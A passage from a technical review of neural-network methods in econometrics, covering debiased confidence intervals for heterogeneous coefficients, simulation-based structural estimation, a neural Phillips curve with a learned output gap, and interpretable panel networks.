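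Out of 1,000 training runs, 383 came within 0.5% of the best fit. Oğuz and Bray therefore read the holding-cost function from all 383 and ignore the weights. The estimated holding cost depends on demand but hardly on the stock of other products, and it is neither linear nor quadratic, the two shapes that most inventory studies assume. The model also has two ordinary parameters, the value of a sale (0.41 on average) and the cost of receiving a delivery (6.79). By these estimates, a delivery costs about as much as 17 lost sales.

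Across the 383 runs, these parameters have standard deviations of only 0.008 and 0.003. These figures measure variation between training runs and leave out sampling error. The paper derives standard errors, but its theorem assumes that the data identify every parameter. A network's weights violate this assumption because one can reorder its hidden units without changing its output.

### A network outside the economic model

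*Estimating Parameters of Structural Models Using Neural Networks* (Wei and Jiang, 2024) uses a neural network to estimate the parameters of an economic model that somebody else has specified. The network is not part of that model. The analyst draws parameter values at random from a chosen range, simulates a dataset from the model for each draw, and summarises each dataset by moments such as means and covariances. The network learns to predict the parameters from these moments. The analyst then enters the moments of the real data to get the estimates.

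As the number of simulated datasets grows, the network's output approaches the average parameter value given the moments, with the chosen range as the prior. Wei and Jiang point out that many combinations of weights minimise the loss equally well, and that any of them can be used. The analyst can also check the network by simulating more data with known parameters, which is impossible for a network that has to represent the economy itself.

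Wei and Jiang's main example is a model of people who search for a hotel online and may book one. With 30 hotels there are more than ten billion possible combinations of clicks and bookings, so the usual estimator has to smooth the likelihood, and its results depend on the amount of smoothing. In simulations, the true effect of abolishing search costs was to raise the share of people who book by 14.1 percentage points. The network's estimates implied an increase of 13.5 points, and the usual estimator's implied between 16.1 and 17.3. On 1,055 real searches, the network produced a price coefficient of −0.24 in about four minutes. The usual method took half an hour and gave estimates ranging from −0.16 to −0.39. Wei and Jiang expect little gain for dynamic choices such as the detergent orders, where solving the model takes most of the time.

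These estimates have the same interpretation as those from any other estimator, and they need identification just as much. If the moments contained no information about a parameter, the network would still return the middle of the range as its estimate. An analyst can check for this by comparing the standard deviation from the network with that of the range. For the price coefficient, the range from −0.5 to 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.29, and the network's is 0.08. The utility of booking nothing is less certain. Its range from 2 to 5 has a standard deviation of 0.87, and the network's estimate is 4.04 with a standard deviation of 0.59. Wei and Jiang say their results are not sensitive to the ranges, but for a parameter like this one an analyst should repeat the estimation with a wider range.

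## Putting confidence intervals on averages of varying coefficients

A network such as TasteNet-MNL can give every traveller a different time coefficient, but it does not provide valid standard errors. *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity* (Farrell, Liang and Misra, 2026) solves part of this problem by deriving confidence intervals for averages of these coefficients and of anything computed from them, such as elasticities.

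### From a parameter to a parameter function

The method starts from an ordinary economic model with a loss ℓ(y, t, θ), which measures how badly the parameters θ fit one observation. Here y is the outcome and t contains the variables whose effects matter, such as price. The loss may be a squared error or a negative log-likelihood. Standard estimation chooses the single θ with the lowest average loss.

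Farrell and colleagues replace θ with a parameter function θ(x). As in TasteNet-MNL, a network computes the parameters from the characteristics x, and t enters only through the economic model's loss.

The analyst then chooses a target of the form

μ = E[H(x, θ(x))]

If the target is the average price coefficient, H is the price coefficient. If the target is the average value of time, H is the ratio of the time coefficient to the cost coefficient. H may also depend on a fixed value of t, such as the price at which to calculate an elasticity.

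The obvious estimate of μ is the sample average of H(xᵢ, θ̂(xᵢ)). But if regularisation shrinks every price coefficient by 10%, their average is also 10% too small. A standard error based only on how much the coefficients vary between people leaves out both this bias and the sampling error in θ̂.

### What the correction does

The solution is to average a corrected quantity instead:

ψ = H − H_θ Λ(x)⁻¹ ℓ_θ

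The vector ℓ_θ contains the derivatives of one observation's loss with respect to the parameters. It averages to zero at the true θ(x) among people with the same x. If its average at the estimate is not zero, changing the parameters would improve the fit for those people.

Λ(x) is the average matrix of second derivatives of the loss among people with characteristics x. It measures how sharply the loss curves, which determines how far the parameters should move. −Λ(x)⁻¹ℓ_θ is the step that Newton's method, a standard optimisation algorithm, would take from the current estimate. Multiplying this step by H_θ, the derivatives of H with respect to the parameters, converts it into a change in the target.

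ψ adds to each person's H the change from one Newton step based on that person's own outcome. For a single person this change is mostly noise, but its average over the sample removes most of the network's bias. Because ψ − μ is an orthogonal score, only products of the errors in θ̂ and Λ̂ remain.

Correcting for an estimated function usually requires a new derivation for each problem, using derivatives with respect to a whole function. Ordinary derivatives suffice here because each person's loss depends on θ(·) only through θ(x), a short list of numbers, at that person's x. At every x, the true parameters satisfy E[ℓ_θ | x] = 0. Differentiating this condition shows that a small change in the distribution of the data moves θ(x) by −Λ(x)⁻¹ times the resulting change in the average of ℓ_θ at x, where Λ(x) is the average second derivative of the loss conditional on x. The formula is the same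 for a conventional two-step estimator, except that the average second derivative is not conditional on x.

The software that trains the network can calculate all these derivatives automatically. The analyst does not need an explicit formula for H, as long as H changes smoothly with the parameters.

### The linear case by hand

Take a regression with one variable t, in which both the constant and the slope depend on x:

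y = α(x) + β(x)t + error

The target is the average slope, so H = β(x) and H_θ = (0, 1). With the loss ½[y − α(x) − β(x)t]², the first derivatives are −e and −te, where e is the residual y − α(x) − β(x)t. The second derivatives are 1, t and t². If m(x) is the average of t given x,

Λ(x) = [1, m(x); m(x), E(t²|x)]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The determinant is E(t²|x) − m(x)², which is the variance of t given x. Call it v(x). The second row of the inverse is (−m(x), 1)/v(x), so

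ψ = β(x) + [t − m(x)] e / v(x)

Suppose that school districts with certain characteristics have 20 students per teacher on average, with a variance of 4, and that the network's slope for them is −1. One of these districts has 22 students per teacher and scores 3 points above the network's prediction. Its correction is 2 × 3/4 = 1.5, so ψ is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. A large class that does better than predicted is evidence that the slope is less negative than −1.

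Suppose the network's slope is too low by 0.2 everywhere. If m(x) and v(x) are correct, the correction averages 0.2 and removes the whole error. If the estimate of v(x) is 10% too high, the correction averages 0.182, leaving an error of 0.018.

When t is a treatment dummy, v(x) is p(x)[1 − p(x)], where p(x) is the probability of treatment. The formula then becomes the standard doubly robust estimator of an average treatment effect.

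If the slope varies, regressing residuals on residuals, as in the partially linear model, estimates an average slope that gives more weight to districts where class size varies more. Suppose half the districts have a slope of −1 and a class-size variance of 1, and the other half have a slope of −3 and a variance of 4. The residual regression converges to −2.6, while the average of ψ converges to −2, the simple average slope. If the slope is constant, both methods estimate the same number, but the average of ψ is usually less precise because it does not use the fact that the slope is constant.

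### The algorithm

The full procedure combines ψ with cross-fitting:

1. Divide the sample at random into K equal parts, for example five.
2. Set one part aside and split the remaining observations into two halves, A and B.
3. Train the network on half A to get θ̂(x).
4. For each observation in half B, calculate the second derivatives of the loss at θ̂(x). Regress each of them on x, for instance with another network, to get Λ̂(x).
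5. Calculate ψ̂ᵢ for each observation in the part set aside.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each of the other parts.
7. Average all the ψ̂ᵢ to get μ̂. Its standard error is √[Σᵢ(ψ̂ᵢ − μ̂)²]/n, and the 95% interval is μ̂ ± 1.96 standard errors.

Step 2 requires two halves because the second derivatives usually depend on θ̂. In a logit, for example, they contain the estimated choice probabilities. In the linear case they contain only t, so steps 3 and 4 can both use all the remaining observations. Λ̂ does not depend on H, so the same fitted networks can be used for any number of targets.

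### Variation in t at every x

Because v(x) is in the denominator, identification requires t to vary among observations with the same x. An ordinary regression only needs t to vary somewhere in the sample. Here, if all rural districts had exactly 15 students per teacher, the data would contain no information about the slope in rural districts. The network would still output a slope for them by extending a pattern from other districts.

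When t contains several variables, Λ(x) must be invertible at every x, so time and cost must not be perfectly correlated among similar travellers. A logit also needs choice probabilities that are not too close to 0 or 1, because its second derivatives contain the factor P(1 − P).

To check for failures of this condition, the analyst can standardise t, calculate the smallest eigenvalue of Λ̂(xᵢ) for each person, and look at who has values near zero. In a linear model with one variable, checking v̂(x) is enough. A few extremely large corrections are also a warning sign. However, a heavily penalised regression in step 4 pulls v̂(x) towards its overall average, which can hide a group in which t does not vary.

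If there is such a group, the analyst can leave it out and report an average for everyone else. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of Λ̂ also makes it invertible, but introduces bias.

### How accurate the networks must be

As with the residual regression, the typical errors in θ̂(x) and Λ̂(x) must shrink faster than n^(−1/4), so their mean squared errors must shrink faster than n^(−1/2). *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference* (Farrell, Liang and Misra, 2018; published in *Econometrica* in 2021) proved that deep networks can achieve this. Its results cover networks with many layers of ReLU units and no limit on the size of the weights, whereas earlier results on inference covered networks with one hidden layer of S-shaped units.

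They showed that the mean squared error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−p/(p+d)), apart from a logarithmic factor. Here d is the number of continuous inputs and p is the number of bounded derivatives of the true function, a measure of its smoothness. The error shrinks fast enough if p is greater than d. The 2026 paper improves the rate to n^(−2p/(2p+d)), so p only has to exceed d/2. With ten continuous characteristics, the true function must have 6 bounded derivatives instead of 11. (deep-inference's *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity*, a page of software documentation, still gives the older rate and calls it optimal, which it is not.)

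Dummy variables in x don't count towards d. The variables in t don't either, because the network does not have to learn how t affects the outcome. A plain network that takes both x and t as inputs does have to learn this, so its error shrinks more slowly.

We can learn little from this theorem about any particular sample. With 40,507 observations, two continuous inputs and p = 2, n^(−2/3) is about 0.0008, but the logarithmic factor, log⁴n, is about 12,700, so their product is more than 10. Also, the theorem is about the network with the lowest possible loss, which training may not find.

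### Loan offers in South Africa

Farrell and colleagues apply the method to an experiment that Bertrand and others published in 2010. A South African lender mailed offers of short-term loans to its customers and randomised both the interest rate and the content of the advertising. The analysis uses the 40,507 high-risk customers, of whom 2,371, or 5.9%, applied for a loan.

The model is a logit in which the utility of applying is θ₁(x) + θ₂(x)r, where r is the interest rate. The intercept θ₁ depends on eight customer characteristics and eleven features of the advertisement, while the rate coefficient θ₂ depends only on the customer characteristics. The network has two hidden layers of ten units each, and cross-fitting splits the data into 20 parts. The lender randomised the rate, so it varies among similar customers.

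At the average rate of 8.4%, the average marginal effect is −0.263, with a 95% interval from −0.354 to −0.173. Raising the rate by one percentage point therefore lowers the share who apply by about 0.26 percentage points. A simple model without varying coefficients gives −0.2505 on the same sample, and the original study reported −0.29. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the original finding is robust to differences between customers. The interval supports this conclusion, but it also includes effects about a third larger or smaller than the estimate.

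They then calculate the most profitable interest rate for each customer. Expected profit depends on the probability of applying, the probability of default and the 1% return that the lender could earn elsewhere. The best rate has no explicit formula, so a computer has to search for it, but it changes smoothly with θ and is therefore a valid H. These are the results:

| Target | Estimate | 95% interval |
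|---|---|---|
| Average marginal effect of the rate | −0.263 | −0.354 to −0.173 |
| Average of the best rates | 14.26% | 13.26% to 15.26% |
| Expected profit per $1 loan offered | $0.0495 | $0.0461 to $0.0530 |

The corrected estimate of expected profit lies outside the naive interval, which treats the network's coefficients as known. An analyst who skipped the correction would have reported a misleadingly precise number.

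Even the corrected intervals for the rate and the profit are probably too narrow, because Farrell and colleagues treated the estimated coefficients of their default model as known. The data contain only 280 defaults, so they used a simple model with the same coefficients for everyone.

The profit figure also assumes that the lender knows each customer's true θ(x). For a lender that would set rates using θ̂(x), Farrell and colleagues suggest using the uncorrected average. This will probably overstate profit if the profit calculation also uses the estimated demand, because each rate is chosen to maximise profit under that estimate. A fresh randomised sample would give a fairer test of the pricing rule.

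### The same data with a forest and a plain network

The average best rate of 14.26% is far above the average offer of 8.4%, so it depends heavily on the shape of the demand curve. To show how much this shape matters, Farrell and colleagues fitted three kinds of model to the same 40,507 customers, using only the interest rate, which took 46 different values.

A random forest, which averages many decision trees, gave an implausibly jagged curve with its default settings. With the depth of its trees restricted, it gave a plausible demand curve within the observed rates, as did two plain networks and a logit. Beyond those rates, the models' curves differed completely. Any forest's demand curve becomes flat there because trees extrapolate with a constant, so revenue grows without limit and the best rate is infinite. The plain network followed the logit closely within the data but had very different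 demand and revenue curves outside it. Only the logit gave a reasonable best rate.

Farrell and colleagues conclude that economic structure and machine learning are complements. That is a good argument against setting prices with a plain network, but it does not show that this particular logit is right. A logit that uses the logarithm of the interest rate instead of the rate itself can have the same application rate and marginal effect at 8.4%. Its elasticity is never stronger than about −0.4, so its revenue also grows without limit. With the rate itself in the utility, revenue peaks at about 22%. The two logits fit equally well near 8.4%, so the finite answer comes from the choice of formula, which the interval from 13.26% to 15.26% takes as given.

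### Coverage in simulated choices

Hetzenecker and Osterhaus (2024), in *Deep Learning for the Estimation of Heterogeneous Parameters in Discrete Choice Models*, tested the intervals on simulated choices by travellers from the Swissmetro survey. The true coefficients on cost, time and frequency depended on age, income, sex and who paid for the ticket. Each of 1,000 simulated samples had about 6,800 choices. The penalties in this table apply only to the network that estimates Λ(x):

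| Method | Coverage: cost | Coverage: frequency | Coverage: time | Average standard error, cost | Samples with an outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with the true formula | 95% | 95% | 94% | 0.07 | 0% |
| No penalty | 93% | 93% | 93% | 6.85 | 26% |
| Moderate penalty | 83% | 89% | 88% | 1.70 | 11% |
| Strongest penalty | 40% | 68% | 54% | 0.75 | 4% |
| No penalty, repeated splits | 94% | 94% | 95% | 1.61 | 5% |

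An outlier is a sample in which at least one standard error exceeds 5. Outliers arise when Λ̂(x) is nearly singular for some travellers, which makes their corrections very large. Without a penalty, the intervals cover the true values mainly because they are so wide. Penalising Λ̂ narrows the intervals but adds bias, so coverage falls sharply.

Repeating the random division five times and taking the median worked better. (To save time, Hetzenecker and Osterhaus did this only in samples where the first division had produced an outlier.) Even so, the average standard error for cost was more than 20 times that of the correctly specified logit, and a 5% test detected a nonzero cost coefficient in only 48% of samples. With 50,000 travellers, coverage was still 94–95% and the standard errors were much smaller. These intervals therefore suit large datasets better than a typical travel survey.

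A logit with the same coefficients for everyone is a risky alternative. Its standard errors were small, but its estimates were so biased that its confidence intervals never contained the true averages.

Another example from Farrell and colleagues supports repeating the random division of the data. They used 27,985 US zip code areas to compare the share of people without health insurance in sparsely and densely populated states. Their four cross-fitted estimates of the average difference ranged from 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points, each with a standard error of about 0.4. They describe the estimates as consistent with each other. But all four use the same data, so they differ because of the random divisions and the fitting methods, and the standard error of any one estimate does not fully reflect this variation.

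### What the intervals do not cover

The method gives no interval for one person's θ(x). In the loan data, the estimated marginal effects vary considerably between customers, but this variation reflects both real differences and estimation error. An analyst can instead average ψ over a group chosen in advance, such as low-income customers, as long as the group is large. For inference at a single x, Farrell and colleagues refer readers to the generalised random forests of Athey, Tibshirani and Wager.

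It is still difficult to put confidence intervals on averages of ratios, such as the value of time β_time/β_cost. For this ratio, the derivative H_θ contains the term −β_time/β_cost², so when the cost coefficient is near zero, the correction can be even less stable than the ratio itself.

The intervals also assume that the economic model is correct at every x. If the utility should contain the logarithm of the price, a more flexible θ(x) cannot correct this error, because the price is not an input to the network. Farrell and colleagues suggest testing the model against an unrestricted alternative but leave the theory of such a test to future work.

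Finally, the theorems require independent observations. This excludes most time series, as well as surveys in which each person answers several times, such as the Swissmetro survey. For these surveys, it is sensible to keep all of a person's answers in the same part of the sample and cluster the standard errors by person, although the theorems do not cover this case.

### Learning the correction directly

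Automatic debiasing is an alternative that avoids Λ(x). For many targets, the correction has the form R(x, t) × (y − E[y|x, t]), where R is a weight called the Riesz representer. In the linear case above, R is [t − m(x)]/v(x).

*Automatic Debiased Machine Learning via Riesz Regression* (2021) develops a way to estimate R without knowing its formula. For an average treatment effect, the analyst chooses the function R that minimises the average of

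R(x, t)² − 2[R(x, 1) − R(x, 0)]

If a quarter of the people with some x receive the treatment, the expected loss at that x is ¼R₁² + ¾R₀² − 2R₁ + 2R₀. Minimizing this loss gives R₁ = 4 and R₀ = −4/3, which are the familiar weights of one over the probability of treatment and minus one over the probability of no treatment. The analyst never has to estimate or invert those probabilities. *De-Biased Machine Learning of Global and Local Parameters Using Regularized Riesz Representers* (2018) pointed out this advantage, and *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) adds that avoiding these steps can make estimates more stable when some probabilities are small.

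A network can also estimate R and the outcome together. *RieszNet and ForestRiesz* (2021) introduced a design in which both share their first layers. According to *Outcome-adapted Automatic Debiased Machine Learning* (2026), R in the original version is just a linear function of those layers' output.

Each target needs its own R, whereas a single estimate of Λ(x) can be used for all targets and also shows where identification is weak. Farrell and colleagues compared the two methods in simulations of an average treatment effect, with 5,000 observations and a single characteristic, and found that they performed almost identically. The 95% intervals covered the true effect 94.4% of the time with Λ and 94.0% with R, and were about equally long.

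Automatic debiasing does not require a structural model. It can therefore put a confidence interval on the average marginal effect from a plain network if the network is accurate enough and the input varies continuously among otherwise similar people.

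## Grouping inputs so that network components have economic names

Some quantities that matter in economics, such as how far an economy is running above its capacity or what inflation the public as a whole expects, appear in no dataset. A regression that needs such a quantity has to use a proxy, and the result can depend heavily on which one the analyst picks. A third form of partial interpretability lets a network build the proxy. The analyst sorts the inputs into groups, gives each group its own sub-network, and adds up the sub-networks' outputs. The analyst can then give each output an economic name based on the inputs in its group.

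### The Phillips curve and its missing variables

The main example is the Phillips curve, an equation that links inflation to how busy the economy is. When firms run short of workers and capacity, wages and prices tend to rise faster. In a form suitable for forecasting, the equation is

πₜ₊₁ = θₜEₜ + γₜgₜ + ζₜcₜ + error

Here π is inflation, E is inflation expectations, c is the price of oil and other commodities, and g is the output gap. Expectations matter because firms that expect their costs to rise by 5% will raise their own prices now. *The Expectations Gap* (Schibuola and Martinez, 2021) defines the output gap as the percentage difference between actual and potential GDP. If the economy produces 102 and could sustain 100, the gap is 2%.

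Potential GDP can't be observed, and standard methods of estimating it gave output gaps of opposite signs for 2012–2017. Economists usually fit a smooth trend to GDP or unemployment, call the deviation from that trend the gap, and use the gap in a second regression as if it were observed data. Random errors in the gap then bias its estimated coefficient γ towards zero, so a poor measure can make it look as if economic activity no longer affects inflation.

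### One sub-network per group

Goulet Coulombe (2022), in *A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap*, estimates the gap, the expectations and their effects on inflation in one step. The network has four sub-networks, or "hemispheres", and its forecast is the sum of their outputs:

| Component | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Long-run expectations | Calendar time only |
| Short-run expectations | Surveys of forecasters and consumers, past inflation, price indexes, time |
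| Real activity | Labour market, industrial production, national accounts, time |
| Commodities | Oil, gas and metals prices, time |

The inputs come from a public database of 248 quarterly US series that starts in 1960. Each series enters with four lags and three moving averages. The network has more than two million weights, and the main estimates use data up to the end of 2019, at most 240 quarters. With over 8,000 weights per quarter, no single weight can be interpreted. Only the four outputs can be, and they are in percentage points of inflation.

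A network of this size can easily memorise its training data. Goulet Coulombe therefore trained 300 networks, each on a random 85% of the quarters, and calculated the components for a given quarter only from the roughly 45 networks that had not trained on it. The spread between the networks provides 68% uncertainty bands, so even if the bands are correct, the true value lies outside them about a third of the time.

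The components can be given economic names because of separability, the assumption that the groups affect inflation independently of each other. Within a group, inputs can interact in any way. For instance, job vacancies can matter more when working hours are long. But a tight labour market must add the same amount to inflation whether people expect inflation of 2% or 8%. Without this restriction, every hidden unit would mix all the inputs, so none could be given an economic name.

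Goulet Coulombe suggests testing the restriction by comparing the grouped network's forecasts with those of an ordinary network that has the same inputs but no groups. The ordinary network was not among the models that came closest to the grouped network in accuracy. This shows that the restriction is useful, but it is little evidence that the restriction is true, because with so few observations even a false restriction can improve forecasts by reducing noise.

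Separability also doesn't fully identify the components. Calendar time is an input to all four sub-networks, so adding a smooth function of time to one component and subtracting it from another leaves the forecast unchanged. The same problem arises when a variable enters both a linear part and a network. Slow trends in the contributions therefore can't be identified, although Goulet Coulombe calls the contributions completely identified. For example, a gradual fall in inflation since 1980 could be attributed to expectations or to real activity.

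### Separating the gap from its coefficient

The real-activity component is the product γₜgₜ of a coefficient γₜ and the gap gₜ. If activity adds 2 percentage points to inflation in some quarter, the gap could be 4 with a coefficient of 0.5, or 2 with a coefficient of 1. If the coefficient were constant, only the scale of the gap would be unknown. But if the coefficient can change every quarter, almost any path of the gap is consistent with the same contributions to inflation.

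For many purposes the product is enough, because a central bank mostly wants to know how much activity is adding to inflation. To separate the two factors, Goulet Coulombe's second version lets the coefficient depend on calendar time alone and the gap on the activity data alone:

πₜ₊₁ = L(t) + θ(t)E(prices, surveys) + γ(t)g(activity) + ζ(t)c(commodities) + error

L is the long-run component. To see how the grouping helps, suppose the activity indicators move identically in 1975 and 2005, but inflation rises by 2 points in 1975 and by 0.5 points in 2005, with everything else equal. The gap must have changed by the same amount both times, so its coefficient must have fallen to a quarter of its earlier value.

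Three conventions are still needed to fix the gap's sign, scale and level. The coefficients must not be negative, since reversing the signs of both γ and g would leave the forecast unchanged. A positive coefficient is therefore not a finding. The gap's standard deviation is set equal to that of the Congressional Budget Office's output gap. Adding 1 to the gap in every quarter would also leave the forecast unchanged if the long-run component fell by γ(t), so Goulet Coulombe gives each component except the long-run one an average of zero over the sample. A "positive" gap is then one above its historical average, whereas in textbooks it means output above potential. This difference affects how to interpret the finding that the gap was slightly negative for most of the 2010s.

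The assumption about the coefficient is more restrictive than these conventions. It rules out a convex Phillips curve, in which extra demand raises inflation more when the economy is already overheated, because the coefficient would then have to depend on the gap. If the true curve is convex, the estimated gap absorbs the curvature, as Goulet Coulombe acknowledges. Suppose slack of −2 lowers inflation by 2 points, but excess demand of +2 raises it by 6. With γ(t) equal to 1, the estimated gaps would be −2 and +6. An estimated gap of 6 could therefore mean very large excess demand or moderate excess demand on a steep part of the curve, and the data used here can't distinguish between them.

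### Forecasts, the coefficient and 2021

Goulet Coulombe tested the forecasts on data from 2008 to the third quarter of 2021. The targets were consumer price inflation and core inflation (which leaves out food and energy) in the next quarter, and average inflation over the next year. Leaving out 2020, the forecasts improved on the accuracy of an autoregression with four lags by 10% to 25%. The forecasts closest to them in accuracy came from the average inflation rate of the past ten years, a Phillips curve regression with oil prices and survey expectations, and sometimes a random forest.

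Leaving out 2020 helps the network a lot, because its forecasts after the first lockdown were far too low. One reasonable defence is that Goulet Coulombe's extended version, which adds a sub-network to predict the size of the forecast error, indicated unprecedented uncertainty for the third and fourth quarters of 2020 although its training data ended in 2019. A user would therefore have had good reason to disregard those two forecasts in advance. But the comparison drops all of 2020, and for the one-year forecasts the first half of 2021 as well. Goulet Coulombe, Frenette and Klieber (2023) later turned the extension into a general method for modelling volatility in *From Reactive to Proactive Volatility Modeling with Hemisphere Neural Networks*.

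The networks' advantage was largest in 2021. Their one-year forecasts put average inflation from late 2020 to autumn 2021 at about 4%, compared with 2.5% from the regression with survey expectations. A model that extracts the gap from unemployment predicted inflation below the central bank's target. However, one version of the network separates the gap from its coefficient so that the gap can be read. In the last four quarters, when inflation took off, this version was less accurate than the one without the separation, both for headline inflation and for core inflation one quarter ahead.

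The estimated coefficient declines over the sample, and the decline speeds up sharply around 1980, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker was bringing inflation down. The coefficient recovers gently from the 2000s, whereas in conventional regressions it is close to zero after 2008. The recovery is not robust, since it practically vanished when Goulet Coulombe trained the network to predict core inflation. The more reliable result is that the estimated contribution of activity to inflation is larger throughout the sample than in conventional regressions.

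In the 2022 draft, Goulet Coulombe attributed the inflation of 2021 first to a sudden jump in the expectations component and then to a very large gap. A consumer survey of expected inflation is the most influential input to the expectations component, but Goulet Coulombe traces the jump mainly to two indexes of producer prices, which accelerated faster in the third quarter of 2020 than at any time since 1960. These indexes were in the expectations group, and an analyst who had put them with commodities would probably have described the same event as a cost shock.

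### Later versions and other countries

The explanation of the 2021 inflation surge has since changed. Goulet Coulombe's October 2024 revision and the journal version, Goulet Coulombe (2025), attribute the surge to a large positive gap from late 2020 and drop expectations from the summary of the result. All versions find that conventional Phillips curves understate the effect of real activity. But the split between demand and expectations has changed, and that split is the main thing a policymaker would want from this network, because the two call for different responses.

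The estimates of the gap itself held up well as new data arrived. In Goulet Coulombe's *Forecasting and Understanding US Inflation with Artificial Intelligence*, an update with data to mid-2022, a network trained only on data up to 2019 still gives a gap well above zero for most of 2021 and for 2022. The gap based on unemployment did not match it until early 2022, about a year late.

Tatarinovs and Fals (2024) applied the design to the euro area in their student thesis, *Phillips Curve in the Eurozone*. They built on Goulet Coulombe's code and added a sub-network for inflation that spills over from abroad. Their network forecast euro-area inflation more accurately than a linear regression and a standard time series model. They also conclude that it estimates the output gap better than conventional filtering, but forecast errors cannot establish this because nobody observes the true gap.

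*Inflation Unpacked* (Allon-Pineda) finds that commodity prices explain much of the short-term movement in Philippine inflation, such as during the 2014–15 oil glut, while real activity matters more over the medium term. The long-run expectations component stays between 3.5% and 4.5%. Allon-Pineda considers this broadly consistent with the central bank's target of 2–4%, but the upper half of that range is above the target. If the components are normalised as in the US network, their level reflects average inflation over the sample as much as it reflects expectations.

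### Does the component deserve to be called the output gap?

Goulet Coulombe uses "output gap" loosely, for any hidden indicator of how far demand exceeds supply rather than the deviation of measured output from a trend. By that definition, the case for the name is good. The component uses only data on activity, and it enters the equation where theory puts the gap. Its history barely changes when the training data end in 2007 instead of 2019. Networks trained to predict core inflation or inflation over the next year also produce gaps with the same overall pattern, as expected if they all measure one underlying state of the economy. The conventional gaps often contradict each other, so none of them can be taken as the true one either.

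The first argument against calling the component an "output gap" is that it makes almost no use of output. Goulet Coulombe shuffled the history of one variable at a time and measured how much the component changed. Weekly hours in manufacturing and an index of job vacancies mattered most, while GDP and the unemployment rate hardly mattered. Adding the Congressional Budget Office's output gap to the inputs left the estimate unchanged. The component is therefore at best a measure of labour shortage.

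The component also depends on what the network is trained to predict. When Goulet Coulombe replaced inflation with the Federal Reserve's interest rate, the gap looked much more like a conventional one. The gap also varies with the measure of inflation. In the second quarter of 2021, the gap from headline inflation was negative, while the other two were clearly positive. Because training selects whatever activity data predict inflation, the component can include things other than excess demand, such as a fall in the number of people willing to work, which, like excess demand, raises vacancies.

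The same problem is easier to see in a version with an extra component for credit conditions. A theoretical model by Sims and Wu implies that easy credit lowers inflation if the output gap stays the same. In a regression with the Chicago Fed's published credit index, Goulet Coulombe found almost no such effect. The network's own credit index did have an effect, although it was only mildly correlated with the published one. Goulet Coulombe takes this as some support for the theory. But the network constructed its index to predict inflation, so predicting inflation better than the published index does is weak evidence that it measures credit.

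There is a further reason for caution about a gap built largely on vacancies. Employ America, a US research group, pointed out that inflation fell in late 2022 while job openings stayed very high, which a Phillips curve based on the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people could not explain. A network that relies on vacancies is a different model, but it could fail in the same way.

On balance, "the contribution of real activity to inflation" is an accurate name for the product γₜgₜ, apart from slow trends. The factor g is better described as an activity index that predicts inflation. Calling it the output gap encourages people to use it for purposes its construction does not support, such as estimating how much GDP could grow without straining capacity.

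### Measuring the groups' contributions afterwards

The groups don't have to be separate inside the network. Montes-Galdón (2026), in *Deep-π*, feeds 122 monthly US indicators into one network and measures the contribution of each group only after training. The quantity of interest is trend inflation, the persistent part of inflation that remains when temporary shocks have faded. Writing T for the trend and u for the network's output,

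πₜ = Σₚ φₚπₜ₋ₚ + (1 − Σₚ φₚ)Tₜ + error

Tₜ = ρTₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ)uₜ

If ρ were 0.9, the trend would move a tenth of the way towards u each month. The first equation makes T a trend, because if T stayed at 2% and there were no shocks, inflation would settle at 2%. The trend's level and scale therefore do not depend on a convention, unlike the gap's. Doubling T would require halving its coefficient, but the coefficients on past inflation already determine that coefficient.

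In Montes-Galdón's model, trend inflation depends entirely on the indicators, whereas most models let an unobserved shock move the trend each month and so don't show why it moved. Montes-Galdón sorts the indicators into nine groups and divides each month's u among them with Shapley values. One version of the trend is fitted to current inflation and the other to inflation over the next year. The paper also uses two network designs. One compresses each month's indicators into a single number, and the other first averages them with those from earlier months in which conditions were similar.

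The current trend reached between 6.7% and 7.5% after the pandemic. The employment group, which includes vacancies, accounts for 41–52% of its rise in both designs. This fits Goulet Coulombe's emphasis on the labour market, though the two studies use similar data and the same episode. The trends rose by 4.9 to 5.6 percentage points, and prices, including energy and commodity prices, account for at most 0.7 points of that.

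In one design, most of the rise in the forward-looking trend comes from real activity and employment, while in the other it comes mainly from the surge in money and credit in 2020. Neither design forecasts significantly better than the other, so Montes-Galdón rightly treats the difference as model uncertainty. This uncertainty seriously limits the models' usefulness to a central bank that has to decide whether money growth or the labour market was the problem.

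The forecasts were good. In early 2021, professional forecasters expected inflation of 2.2% over the following year, while the forward-looking trend implied close to 4%. Actual inflation was 7.3%. But the professionals anticipated the later fall sooner. Between December 2020 and November 2023, the model was more accurate than a random walk and a standard trend model, but only about as accurate as an autoregression.

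Montes-Galdón also found sizeable interactions between the indicators. This is evidence against separability, although it concerns the trend and not next quarter's inflation. A hemisphere network has to ignore such interactions between its groups, while Shapley values divide them up by a rule. But the hemisphere network's components are part of the model, so they don't depend on the choice of attribution method. Neither approach shows that a group is a cause. Employment, as Montes-Galdón notes, reflects both the supply of labour and the demand for it.

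### Layers with a readable formula

A component can also get its meaning from the formula that computes it. Yang, Zheng and E (2020), in *Interpretable Neural Networks for Panel Data Analysis in Economics*, designed a network for panel data, which follow many people over time. They used it to predict whether residents of a Chinese city had a job in a given month, based on six months of payments into seven insurance schemes. (One of the seven is a housing fund.) The network has four steps:

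1. An S-shaped function turns each payment into a number close to 0 or 1. With the estimated weights it switches at a payment of about 16, so it shows in effect whether the person paid.
2. A weighted sum of the seven results, passed through another S-shaped function, gives one score x between 0 and 1 per month.
3. A "persistent change filter" measures how long the score has been high or low.
4. A logit turns the filter's output into a probability of employment.

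The filter is the unusual part. It keeps two running totals, one for high scores and one for low scores:

pₜ₊₁ = [1 − k(1 − xₜ₊₁)]pₜ + xₜ₊₁

qₜ₊₁ = [1 − kxₜ₊₁]qₜ + (1 − xₜ₊₁)

The values p and q start at x₁ and 1 − x₁, and the output is p − q. If k is 1, a score of 0 resets p and a score of 1 resets q. The scores 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 give 3, for three months since the switch to 1, and 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 give −2. With a smaller k, one odd month changes the output less. The scores 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 give 2 when k is 1 but 3.25 when k is 0.5, which is preferable if the zero is just a missing record. The k estimated in training was almost exactly 1. When Yang and colleagues deleted 10% of the payments at random, k fell to 0.89, as it should when records are missing.

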